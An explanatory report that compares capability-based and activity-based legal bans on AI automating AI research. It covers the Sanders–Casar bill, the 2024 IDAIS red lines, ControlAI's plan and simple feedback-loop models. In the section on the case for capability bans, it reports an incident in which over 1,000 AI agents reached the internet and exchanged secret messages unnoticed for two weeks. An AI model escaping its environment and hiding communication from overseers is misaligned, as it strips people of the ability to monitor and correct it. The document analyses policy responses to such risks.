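# Capability-based and activity-based bans on automated AI research

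## What automated AI research is and the two ways of banning it

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers: choosing, coding, running and interpreting the experiments that produce better AI. The leading AI companies already give a good deal of this work to their own models. When the improved models help build still better ones, the process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to the early computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". They warn that as AI does more of the research, people understand and control less of it and have less time to react to its results.

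Proposals to stop this process by law mostly take one of two forms. A capability-based ban forbids building or holding a system because of what it can do, as the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would. An activity-based ban forbids using AI to train or improve AI, but allows the same system to be used for anything else. Mixed rules forbid, delay or supervise different uses of a system depending on its capability. The two bans differ in how they treat a research-capable model, meaning a model able to automate a large part of AI research, whether or not anyone uses it for that.

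### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a very large neural network that is among the most capable of its time. What it has learned is stored in a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Developers train the model in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next piece of an enormous body of human-made text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions carried out well, and after that they give it tasks such as programming problems and reinforce behaviour that earns a reward. The weights stay fixed after training, but the model can still do better if it gets more computing time to reason, or tools such as web search.

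*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes this recipe and adds that over the past year the later stages have started to use more computing power than pretraining. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also found that gains increasingly come from training after the initial stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. A rule focused on the large pretraining run would therefore miss a growing part of what makes models better.

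Much of the work is experimental, because nobody knows in advance which variant of the recipe will succeed. Toner and colleagues divide this work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide how to allocate scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch the runs for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiencies and assemble datasets. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, and they credit this largely to many small changes that accumulate.

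Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes which of these steps Claude, the company's family of models, now does. Automation has gone furthest in engineering. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested settings one by one, found the debugging flag that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The same work would normally have taken a person two or three days.

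Claude also runs experiments towards goals set by someone else. One safety project studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. A group of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

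Deciding what to do next is the part of research that remains most human, and the evidence on how well models do it is more limited. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful turn, and had its models propose the next step instead. A second Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's proposal 64 per cent of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20 per cent of the time. Because the 64 per cent figure comes from moments when researchers chose badly, it is better evidence of the trend from one model to the next than of parity with people.

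AI can improve AI by producing better code and designs or by producing training data. If a model writes a more efficient training algorithm or chip layout, the next model can learn more from the same resources. A model that spends a long time on a problem can also produce a proof, a program or a chain of reasoning that developers can use to train the next model. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own play while its design stayed the same.

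Genewein and colleagues, who set out these routes, add another in which many AI systems cooperate. Agents divide the work and specialise, which frees computing power to run more agents, and the larger group can specialise further. Genewein and colleagues are unsure how much this will matter, because today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel.

The data route is limited by where self-training works. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where they cannot. The data route is also the awkward one to cover in a ban. A coding assistant that solves a customer's problem is doing ordinary commercial work, but its solution may become training data for its successor.

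### How far automation has gone

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By September the share was over 90 per cent, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the company's stock-market filing, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. In April OpenAI's president reported a share for his own company similar to Anthropic's May figure, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents worked six hours interactively for every hour an employee worked.

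The share of code is a generous measure, though. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a far lower share for work that Claude directs. None of these shares is an acceleration factor, which outside evaluators tried to estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, Anthropic states in its filing that it could "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress because of the models it expects next.

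Where this leads is a matter of real disagreement. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts together for a closed workshop in July 2025, and Toner and colleagues wrote up the result. Participants had quite different pictures in mind:

- On the "explosion" picture, AI takes over a growing fraction of the research, the boost to productivity goes from 20 per cent to tenfold and then a thousandfold, and each bottleneck falls soon after it appears.
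- On the "fizzle" picture the automation happens just the same, but each further gain in capability costs so much more that progress levels off early.
- Others invoked Amdahl's law, a rule from computing by which the parts of a process that nobody has sped up cap the speed of the whole. If AI writes all the code but cannot devise a research programme, people set the pace.
- On the "expanding pie" picture, progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that only people can make.

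Toner and colleagues doubt that figures like Anthropic's will settle this, because each camp can fit the other's evidence into its own view. One observer may see a rising share of automated tasks as the start of an explosion, while another sees a sign that the easily specified tasks were automated first and that progress will stall. The 2026 figures are ambiguous in this way, since Anthropic reports both a large increase in new code and a new bottleneck in human review. The participants did broadly agree that explosive scenarios are possible and justify preparation now.

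They also disagreed about how much skill at AI research transfers to other fields. Some found it self-evident that a system good enough to automate AI research would be good at most things. Others expected such a system to need costly new data and slow trial and error in each field. This affects the choice of ban, because a capability-based ban also blocks systems that people want for medicine or engineering if research skill comes with general skill, but blocks far fewer of them if developers can keep the two apart.

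### The parts of a prohibition

Anyone drafting either kind of ban has to decide whether the rule applies to a system or an act, and whether it forbids building, possessing or using AI systems. A law might, for example, stop new training while letting companies keep the models they have. The drafter also has to set a threshold, which is a level of skill in a capability-based ban and an amount of AI involvement in an activity-based ban, since few people would want to outlaw using a spelling checker on a research paper. Exceptions might cover alignment research, the work of making AI do what people intend. Finally, the law has to address the developer's state of mind. A developer may discover only after training that a model is research-capable, and the law must specify whether that developer has committed an offence or only has a duty to report.

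*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article by the legal research institute LawAI, discusses two American statutes that illustrate the two forms. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 targets tools by forbidding the distribution of technology primarily designed to decrypt copyrighted works. Its drafters had physical "black boxes" in mind, but pirates used free software instead. Courts then applied the law to lines of code and even to hyperlinks, which brought it into tension with free speech. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act targets an act, intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Read literally, it covered people who shared a password with a partner or looked at social media at work, until courts narrowed it. So neither targeting a tool nor requiring intent keeps a law from catching the wrong people.

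Both kinds of ban run into trouble because they rely on proxies. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle or a toy car is debatable. "Vehicle" is also a proxy for what the rule is meant to protect, perhaps clean air or quiet. If the purpose is to spare visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is overinclusive, because it bans vehicles that emit none. If the purpose is to stop loud music, it is underinclusive, because people can carry speakers in by hand. LawAI argues that some misfit is normal and often worth accepting. A speed limit of 55 is a crude version of "drive safely", but it is far easier to obey and enforce.

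"Able to automate AI research" and "using AI to improve AI" are proxies in this sense. Supporters of the bans fear, roughly, AI progress that outruns human control, which neither phrase describes. A capability-based ban would cover a model that can automate AI research even if it is only ever used to read X-rays. An activity-based ban, taken literally, would prohibit what Conitzer describes doing as an ordinary user in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), which was getting an AI to train a small and rather poor language model from scratch with a single request. It would also prohibit the automated tuning of training settings, a standard technique.

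An activity-based ban is as likely to cover too little as too much. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed missiles that left orbit before completing a full circuit. A developer could similarly try to avoid an activity-based ban by having a person approve each step. Conitzer asks whether it still counts as RSI when people perform some of the steps and the whole process merely runs much faster, and notes that this already seems to be happening.

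### The red line of 2024

The best-known attempt to limit automated AI research shows how easily the two kinds of rule can be mixed. After a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists issued a list of things no AI system should do, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. The first item says that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit ...". It also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

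The opening words describe a capability. On that reading, a model with the skill to build its successor crosses the red line even if it is only ever used for unrelated work. The closing words fit only an activity, because people approve and assist actions, and it is hard to say what approving a skill case by case would mean. One could reconcile the two halves by reading "able" as "in a position to", so that a model may have the skill as long as permissions and monitoring keep it from acting alone. But that would make the red line a rule about security rather than a ban on a capability or an activity.

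The rest of the statement doesn't settle which reading is correct. The item on power-seeking says that no system should "take actions", while those on cyberattacks and deception use "be able to". The passage on enforcement refers to preventing the development of "systems that breach red lines", which suits the capability reading. The World Economic Forum (2025), however, treats red lines of this kind as limits on behaviour, and gives unauthorised self-replication as an example. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) restates the 2024 line twice within a few pages, once as what a system should "be able to" do and once as what it should "be allowed to" do. The difference hardly matters in a scientists' appeal, but in a statute it would determine which companies were breaking the law.

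Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has said what would make the required human approval meaningful. Conitzer compares the approver to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. Judges already tend to defer to such programs, even though they know the setting well. If approvers cannot follow the research, their approval would comply with the wording of the rule but do little to serve its purpose.

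Suppose a company trains a model that can do most of an AI laboratory's research but is licensed only for medical work. The company would violate a capability-based ban as soon as it built the model, but an activity-based ban would be violated only when someone set the model to work on AI. Which rule is better targeted depends on whether a model that can do AI research is already dangerous when it is licensed only for other work, and drafting cannot settle that.

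## Banning any system able to automate AI research

The case for outlawing that medical model starts from how easily its owner could use it for AI research. Training a frontier model takes months and enormous computing power. Once the model exists, moving it from X-rays to AI experiments takes little more than new instructions, and its owner has a strong commercial reason to give them. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* says that a company whose internal model was better than its top researchers and engineers at improving AI would have a "tremendous incentive" to automate its own research. A law that let the company keep the model but banned this use would rely on the company to keep resisting that incentive, probably while suspecting that its competitors had given in.

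Automated AI research could also produce results quickly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today, and that improving software does not require building new factories. Forethought uses an economic model of opposing forces to examine whether progress would then keep accelerating, but supporters of a capability-based ban do not need to settle that question. If a few weeks of illegal research could produce a much stronger model, a regulator who took a few weeks to notice would be too late to prevent it. A ban on systems able to automate the research would apply before the research began.

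A licence for medical work also assumes that the developer knows what its model is doing. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites an incident that came to light in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents worked out how to reach the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Supporters add that even if the developer keeps its word, someone might steal or misuse the model, or the model might act on its own goals.

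These arguments are strongest for a model that could do all of the research. They are weaker for a model that does a large part while people do the rest, because the reliance on people limits how much a company could gain from a few weeks of cheating. Their strength therefore depends a good deal on how much of the research a model must be able to do before a bill bans it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

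The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) contains a version of this position. US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with certain traits thought to lead to it, and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written rules.

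Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar by including systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The change from matching to beating is large, since many people would say that today's best models already match human performance across such a range.

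The pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. It would end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, a company would need a charter from the department to develop or sell such systems. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

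The bill covers automated AI research through its precursor clause, which outlaws any system that displays even one of six traits thought to lead to superintelligence. The clause, which Del Schlangen quotes in the libertarian magazine Reason, defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first on its list is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. The others include the capacity to hack into computers and, according to Roll Call, to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

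The word "capacity" makes this a capability-based ban. A prosecutor would have to show what the system can do, but not that anyone had used it for AI research.

"Could lead to" is a weak test, and its effect on the scope of the ban is unclear. The six traits may be the full list of what is banned, with the phrase only explaining why the drafters chose them. Or they may be examples, in which case the ban also covers any other trait that might lead to superintelligence, possibly including long-term memory or programming skill. A closed list would be safer for the drafters, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too unclear about what it forbids. The test causes little difficulty for automated research under either reading, since it requires only that an intelligence explosion be possible, and participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop broadly agreed that it is.

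Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of the traits, and the ban on deployment covers internal use as well as public release. Including internal use makes sense, because a company that automated its own research would do it privately and might never release the model. The ban on possession goes further, since a company that discovers one of the traits in a finished model cannot comply by keeping the model unused. It would also apply to a university that had downloaded the weights of such a model, or a hospital that ran it on its own computers to read scans.

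### Recklessness, penalties and removal

The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, as Reason points out. American criminal law usually calls people reckless when they consciously disregard a substantial risk. This standard suits AI because developers do not know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. If the bill required intent, a laboratory could train ever larger models and claim each time that it had not expected their capabilities. Under a recklessness standard, a laboratory whose current model already writes most of its code would have trouble claiming that it saw no risk in training the next one. A hospital that bought a diagnostic tool in good faith would have a much better defence.

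It is harder to say which funders the bill would cover. Anyone who put money into Anthropic after reading the forecast of imminent acceleration in its stock-market filing would struggle to deny knowing the risk. A bill with these penalties should specify whether buying shares from another investor counts as funding.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Sanders and Casar compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and add a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that normally means forced dissolution. They would also punish attempts to circumvent the prohibitions, which could cover a company that places a forbidden model with a foreign partner.

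The new department would also supervise the destruction of superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities. The summary's examples of such capabilities are subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The sponsors therefore seem to think that a developer could remove a forbidden trait from a system and keep the rest. This is hard to reconcile with a ban on possession, because the developer has to hold the model while repairing it. Unless the law protects developers during that time, one who reports the trait is confessing to a crime that carries a prison sentence, and lawyers would have good reason to advise developers against looking closely for such traits.

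### Why a ban needs precursors

A shorter law could ban superintelligence without banning its precursors. Katalina Hernandez, a corporate lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, argues that this kind of ban fails when it defines the forbidden system by its outcome, for instance as any AI that could cause human extinction. Nobody can show that a system meets that definition until the harm has happened, when a court case would be useless. Meanwhile, company lawyers will look for ways around the law. Hernandez compares them to multinationals that avoid as much tax as they can without committing tax evasion, and have audited books to prove it. She says a government can tolerate a tax that companies largely avoid, but can't accept a ban on this sort of AI that is "80% avoided".

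Her model is nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The first two are amounts that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb, and the missile figures come from export guidelines, so none of them is strictly a ban. They still illustrate her point, because an inspector can weigh plutonium without predicting what its owner will do with it. For AI she suggests, only as illustrations, thresholds based on capabilities such as autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale or systematic deception.

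The British counterpart to the American bill has the weakness she describes. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill shortly before Sanders and Casar introduced theirs. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI, wrote it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition, which covers systems that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom through their "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This is formally a capability, but a system demonstrates it by defeating the government, so a regulator who wanted to act earlier would have to predict that the system could do so.

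The definition does not name automated AI research. The British bill would also monitor and curtail precursors and create new criminal offences to enforce the ban, but Pinsent Masons' account of those provisions does not mention automated research either. Sobel did tell parliament that superintelligent AI would be "capable of improving itself", but he was describing what a finished superintelligence would do. Sanders and Casar would outlaw a system for its capacity to automate research, even if it is not yet superintelligent. The British bill's wording has little practical importance for now, because private members' bills very rarely become law.

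By Hernandez's standard, the American bill is therefore better, because it names a precursor and names it early. But it lacks a measurable threshold like the 8 kilograms of plutonium that inspectors use. There is no agreed scale for when research becomes "greatly" faster, so someone would have to devise a test before inspectors could apply the clause in the same way.

A rule that is easy to measure can still be a poor one. In 1994 the United States banned semi-automatic "assault weapons", defined partly by make and model and partly by features, along with magazines holding more than ten rounds. Inspectors could check all of this easily. But several of the features had more to do with looking military than with how deadly the gun was, and powerful semi-automatic hunting rifles stayed legal. The bill's own figure of 10^25 operations has some of the same weakness. Engineers can estimate the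 number of operations fairly well, but it becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing.

Hernandez would be stricter than the sponsors on fault. She expects a ban would need strict liability, which makes a violation punishable whatever the violator knew or intended. This is partly because companies could otherwise move their most dangerous projects abroad. Strict liability would be very harsh if combined with a vague threshold and long prison sentences, but it would be easier to defend if the threshold were a number that any engineer could check in advance.

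### Whether the bill outlaws today's models

The main objection to the precursor clause is that it would criminalize companies for models they already run. *Reason* cites the press release that accompanied the bill, in which the sponsors wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Both abilities are on the list of forbidden traits, so by the sponsors' own description the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier laboratories develop today.

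Reason accepts that people could argue about "greatly accelerate". In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast on clearly specified tasks as in an earlier period, and it attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly", but "automate" has no adverb to raise the same question of degree.

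The strength of this objection depends on how much of the research a system must be able to do to "automate the process". If any part is enough, Claude qualifies, and so does ordinary software that tunes training settings. If the system must be able to do the whole process, the evidence from Anthropic does not show that any current model qualifies, because people there still choose the problems.

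Two decent arguments support the stricter reading. First, if "automate" covered any part of the work, the drafters would hardly have needed to add "or greatly accelerate", because nearly every system that speeds up research does so by automating some of it. Second, Sanders and Casar want the new department to license advanced AI under the charter system once the pause ends. If every advanced model had a forbidden trait, the department would have nothing to license, and courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a law with no effect.

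Still, the sponsors described current models in almost the same words as the forbidden trait, and a company deciding whether to delete its main product cannot wait for a judge to decide what the clause means. Even on the stricter reading, "greatly accelerate" might by itself cover current models. The objection is right about the clause Sanders and Casar drafted, but it does not show that every capability-based ban must have the same fault, since a better-drafted clause could state how much of the research a system must be able to automate.

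Other problems would remain even if the ban were better drafted. Much of AI research is software engineering, and a model that is good at one tends to be good at both. Any bank or airline with a large computer system would pay for the skills that Claude used to repair Anthropic's crashing training jobs. A developer cannot easily sell a model that excels at repairing complicated software but can't repair the software that trains AI. The lower the ban's threshold, the more of these general coding models it would take from people who have no interest in AI research.

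Models meant for alignment research are a more awkward case, because many supporters of a ban also want that research to succeed. Anthropic's study of weak models supervising stronger ones was a safety project, but the agents designed the experiments themselves, so it was also automated AI research by any ordinary definition. A model that can do such work can probably also run experiments on making AI more capable. The drafters could exempt models that developers hold only for alignment research, but the exemption would depend on what people do with the model, which would turn the capability-based ban into a mixed rule. Supporters could answer that alignment research needs help from AI mainly because capabilities research is moving so fast, and that a ban which stopped the race would give people time to do the work themselves. This is a fair answer if the ban holds everywhere, but a country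 that imposed it alone would give up the help and still face the race.

The other traits on the list raise a similar problem. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request, so a ban on systems that can deceive humans, read literally, would cover nearly all chatbots, including many with no research ability.

### Replies open to supporters

Supporters could accept that the bill outlaws current frontier models. Sanders has compared AI development to a race towards a cliff and wants to "hit the brakes", and some of the people who build these systems broadly agree. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who backs the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current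 path.

But this is hard to reconcile with how Casar presented the bill. According to Roll Call, he said that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The bill might well spare narrow medical systems, but it would ban the general models that many doctors and scientists use if those models can automate AI research. The ban may also lose the sponsors allies. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the two lawmakers for taking the danger seriously, but asked for "a more measured approach".

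The most direct fix would be to raise the threshold so that the clause covers only systems able to do essentially all of the research without people. This would exempt the coding tools and most of what companies sell today, but it would give regulators less warning. If the steps that only people can do are what hold research back, the acceleration factor (how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it) may stay modest until AI takes over the last of those steps, and then jump. One generation of models might fall well short of the threshold and the next far exceed it. The large numbers of automated researchers that Forethought describes become possible shortly after full automation, so a threshold set exactly there would leave regulators almost no time to act. Drafters could instead choose an intermediate threshold, such as a threefold acceleration, but that would also ban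 some useful models.

An AI law could allow models that existed on a certain date and forbid new ones, much as the assault weapons law let people keep and sell magazines made before it took effect. Companies would not have to delete their products overnight, and nobody could go to prison for something that was legal before the ban. Unlike a magazine, however, a model can be trained further, so an exempted one could be much more capable two years later. The law would have to specify how much a developer may change an old model before it counts as a new one. Companies could also use the exempted models to design new ones, which is the process the ban exists to prevent.

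The sponsors' own summary points to a third way out, which is to remove the trait. If a developer could take the capacity for AI research out of a model and leave its knowledge of medicine and languages intact, most of the overbreadth would go away. Developers can already train a model to refuse certain requests, but the skill stays in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can often undo the refusal with a little more training. Erasing a skill is more ambitious, though it may be feasible for a fairly isolated body of knowledge, such as how to grow a particular virus. Skill at AI research is probably a much worse candidate, because it consists largely of programming, statistics and general reasoning, which customers want the model to keep.

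Under Sanders and Casar's summary, a system is superintelligent if someone can "easily" modify it to become so. If the precursor clause used the same test, a model that could automate AI research would still be illegal even if it refused to. Without that test, a company could keep such a model as long as it had trained the model to decline the work. That would be close to an activity-based ban, except that the promise not to automate research would be built into the software.

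### Casar's call for a short bill

In early November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. On 11 November the podcast *Machine Gods* released an interview in which he called for a "skinny bill" against RSI. He wanted the new Congress to make it a priority and thought some Republicans might vote for it. The existing bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

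Reason reports that Casar, when asked how such a ban would work, pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) only once and never defines it. Its precursor clause instead outlaws any system able to automate research. Casar had described his aim differently in the interview, saying that until people have better control of the situation, "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated".

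Those words describe a process, and a bill that followed them closely would forbid companies to run it. The medical company could then keep using its model to read X-rays. A bill that copied the precursor clause from the larger Act would make the same company delete the model. Both bills would be short and could be called "Ban RSI", so agreeing with the slogan doesn't commit a member of Congress to either one.

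## Banning the use of AI to improve AI

Supporters of banning the use of AI to improve AI, rather than banning the models themselves, argue that the danger lies in a feedback loop. If a company uses a model to develop its successor, the successor may be better at designing the next one, and the improvements may come faster than anyone can check them. Using the same model to read X-rays or repair a bank's software does nothing to speed up AI research, so they see no reason to ban those uses.

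A ban on using AI to improve AI also has practical advantages. A finished model's abilities may surprise its developers, but they know when they have given it access to their training code. The ban could start immediately because today's models could stay in use. People could also keep improving AI themselves, at a pace that others have some chance of following.

### A simple model of the loop

Suppose researchers make AI a little better at AI research, and call that improvement one unit. If each unit leads to r further units, the first unit produces r more, those produce r², and so on. For any r below 1, the total is 1/(1 − r). With r = 0.5 the total is 2, so this feedback doubles the original improvement. With r = 0.9 the total is 10. At r = 1 each round adds as much as the one before, and above 1 each round adds more, so in both cases the total grows without limit.

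If everyone obeyed the ban, r would fall to zero, leaving only the gains people make by themselves. Even a ban that only some people obeyed could greatly reduce the total gains if r is close to 1. For example, halving r from 0.9 reduces the total from 10 to about 1.8. But halving r from 3 leaves it at 1.5, and the total still grows without limit.

The model also suggests that waiting for clear evidence of an explosion is risky. After three rounds, a loop with r = 0.9 has produced 2.7 units and a loop with r = 1.1 has produced 3.3, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data. After thirty rounds, the totals are 9.6 and 164.

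### Delay and harder problems

In real research the next improvement takes time to arrive, and it tends to be harder to find than the last. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds both facts into a model. The counterpart of r is a "reproduction number", a term from epidemiology for how many people each patient infects:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if there were no bottlenecks. The term χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, integration, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as it advances. Gains grow from one generation of models to the next when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

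The delay between generations limits how fast gains can compound, though it does not change whether R is above 1. If R is 2 and a generation takes six months, gains can at most double every six months, however much computing power the company buys. R also falls as a line of research runs out of easy discoveries, so a runaway loop can stop by itself until someone finds a new approach.

Burtsev simulates feedback at several strengths, with a six-month delay. In these runs, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning competence across many kinds of task, lies halfway between today's ability and the limit of the current approach, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) four fifths of the way.

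| Strength of feedback (a) | Years until AGI | Years until ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| 0.5 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| 3 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| 6 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| 15 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Burtsev based the 24 years on surveys of experts and nobody has data good enough to say which value of a is realistic. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, which makes the baseline look slow. The second row is still instructive because the feedback brings ASI forward by about 22 years even though R never reaches 1. A law that applied only to runaway loops would not prevent this acceleration.

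Burtsev's central claim is that self-amplifying improvement begins when R passes 1, "not when it reaches a particular level of intelligence". At today's level of ability, the formula gives R = 1.5 if a = 6 but 0.75 if a = 3, in which case R passes 1 only after further progress. Two equally capable models could therefore be on opposite sides of this threshold, depending on how their owners use them and how much easy progress is left.

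That is a good argument for regulating the process, but it doesn't make capability thresholds irrelevant. In Burtsev's own simulations, χ rises as models become more capable, which raises R, so a capability threshold would still be a rough proxy for the danger.

Burtsev also points out that χ can be high even when people do much of the work, provided they check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently. So a law that only requires a person somewhere in the process might not stop the feedback loop.

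The loop can also run through several companies. In one simulation, three developers each have an R below 1 but share improvements so freely that the group's R is above 1. That group gets from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, while a group of more secretive laboratories takes 6.1. A ban on companies using their own models to improve those models would not cover a loop that runs between companies.

Drafters would also have to decide what counts as improving AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. A ban on using AI in training would cover only the software loop. The chip loops are probably slower, because factories take a long time to build. A ban that also covered the chip loops would apply to much of the semiconductor industry, including firms that have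 never trained a language model.

### The condition in *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's 2024 plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, includes an early activity-based rule, "No AIs improving AIs". The plan also forbids "unbounded" AIs and AIs that can break out of their environment, and it limits general intelligence so that AI systems cannot reach superhuman level. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* explains that an AI is "unbounded" if there is no robust argument that it will not use its dangerous capabilities.

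The condition bars AIs from "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". In the plan's examples, which *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) repeats, an AI may write "trivial functions" and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, may correct typos, but a language model may not train itself by optimising its own parameters. The condition is meant to keep the feedback loop slow enough for people to supervise and understand, and to stop a determined developer from using AI to break through the other limits.

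Nearly all the cases that matter fall between those examples. The critic thinks a function that searches for good training settings is trivial, but doubts that ControlAI would agree. Many programmers already have an AI assistant draft a whole function, which they then edit. They could have written it themselves more slowly, and it is unclear how much time the assistant has to save before its role counts as major.

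*Critique of The Narrow Path* accepts two of the other conditions as reasonable, and perhaps the limit on general intelligence as well, but argues that banning the use of AI to improve AI adds little to them because it addresses only two further dangers. One is that an explosion in capabilities accidentally produces a dangerous model, which the critic considers fairly controversial. The other is that malicious developers use AI to build such a model faster, which the critic thinks other measures would handle better.

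The critic would be right if the other conditions worked perfectly, because the speed of research hardly matters if nobody can build a superhuman or uncontrollable system. But those conditions depend on regulators seeing a dangerous system coming, and fast research gives them less time. It also weakens any limit based on computing power, because developers can do more with the same amount. ControlAI would require a licence for training runs above 10^25 operations. If efficiency triples each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a run just under that limit would, after two years, achieve what takes nine times as much computing today. If automated research raised the yearly gain to tenfold, the same run would achieve what takes a hundred times as much. The condition is therefore useful mainly because it keeps the other limits from going out of date.

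The critic also objects that any line between major and minor roles will be either too restrictive to implement or too weak to be useful. Companies would resist it as hard as they could because it interferes with their basic work.

ControlAI's writers replied in an online discussion that the policy enforcing the condition is narrower than it sounds. It applies only to "found systems", AI systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation rather than code that people write. It therefore exempts most ordinary software, which they said makes it much less burdensome. The critic answered that the rule is still onerous because nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, are found this way.

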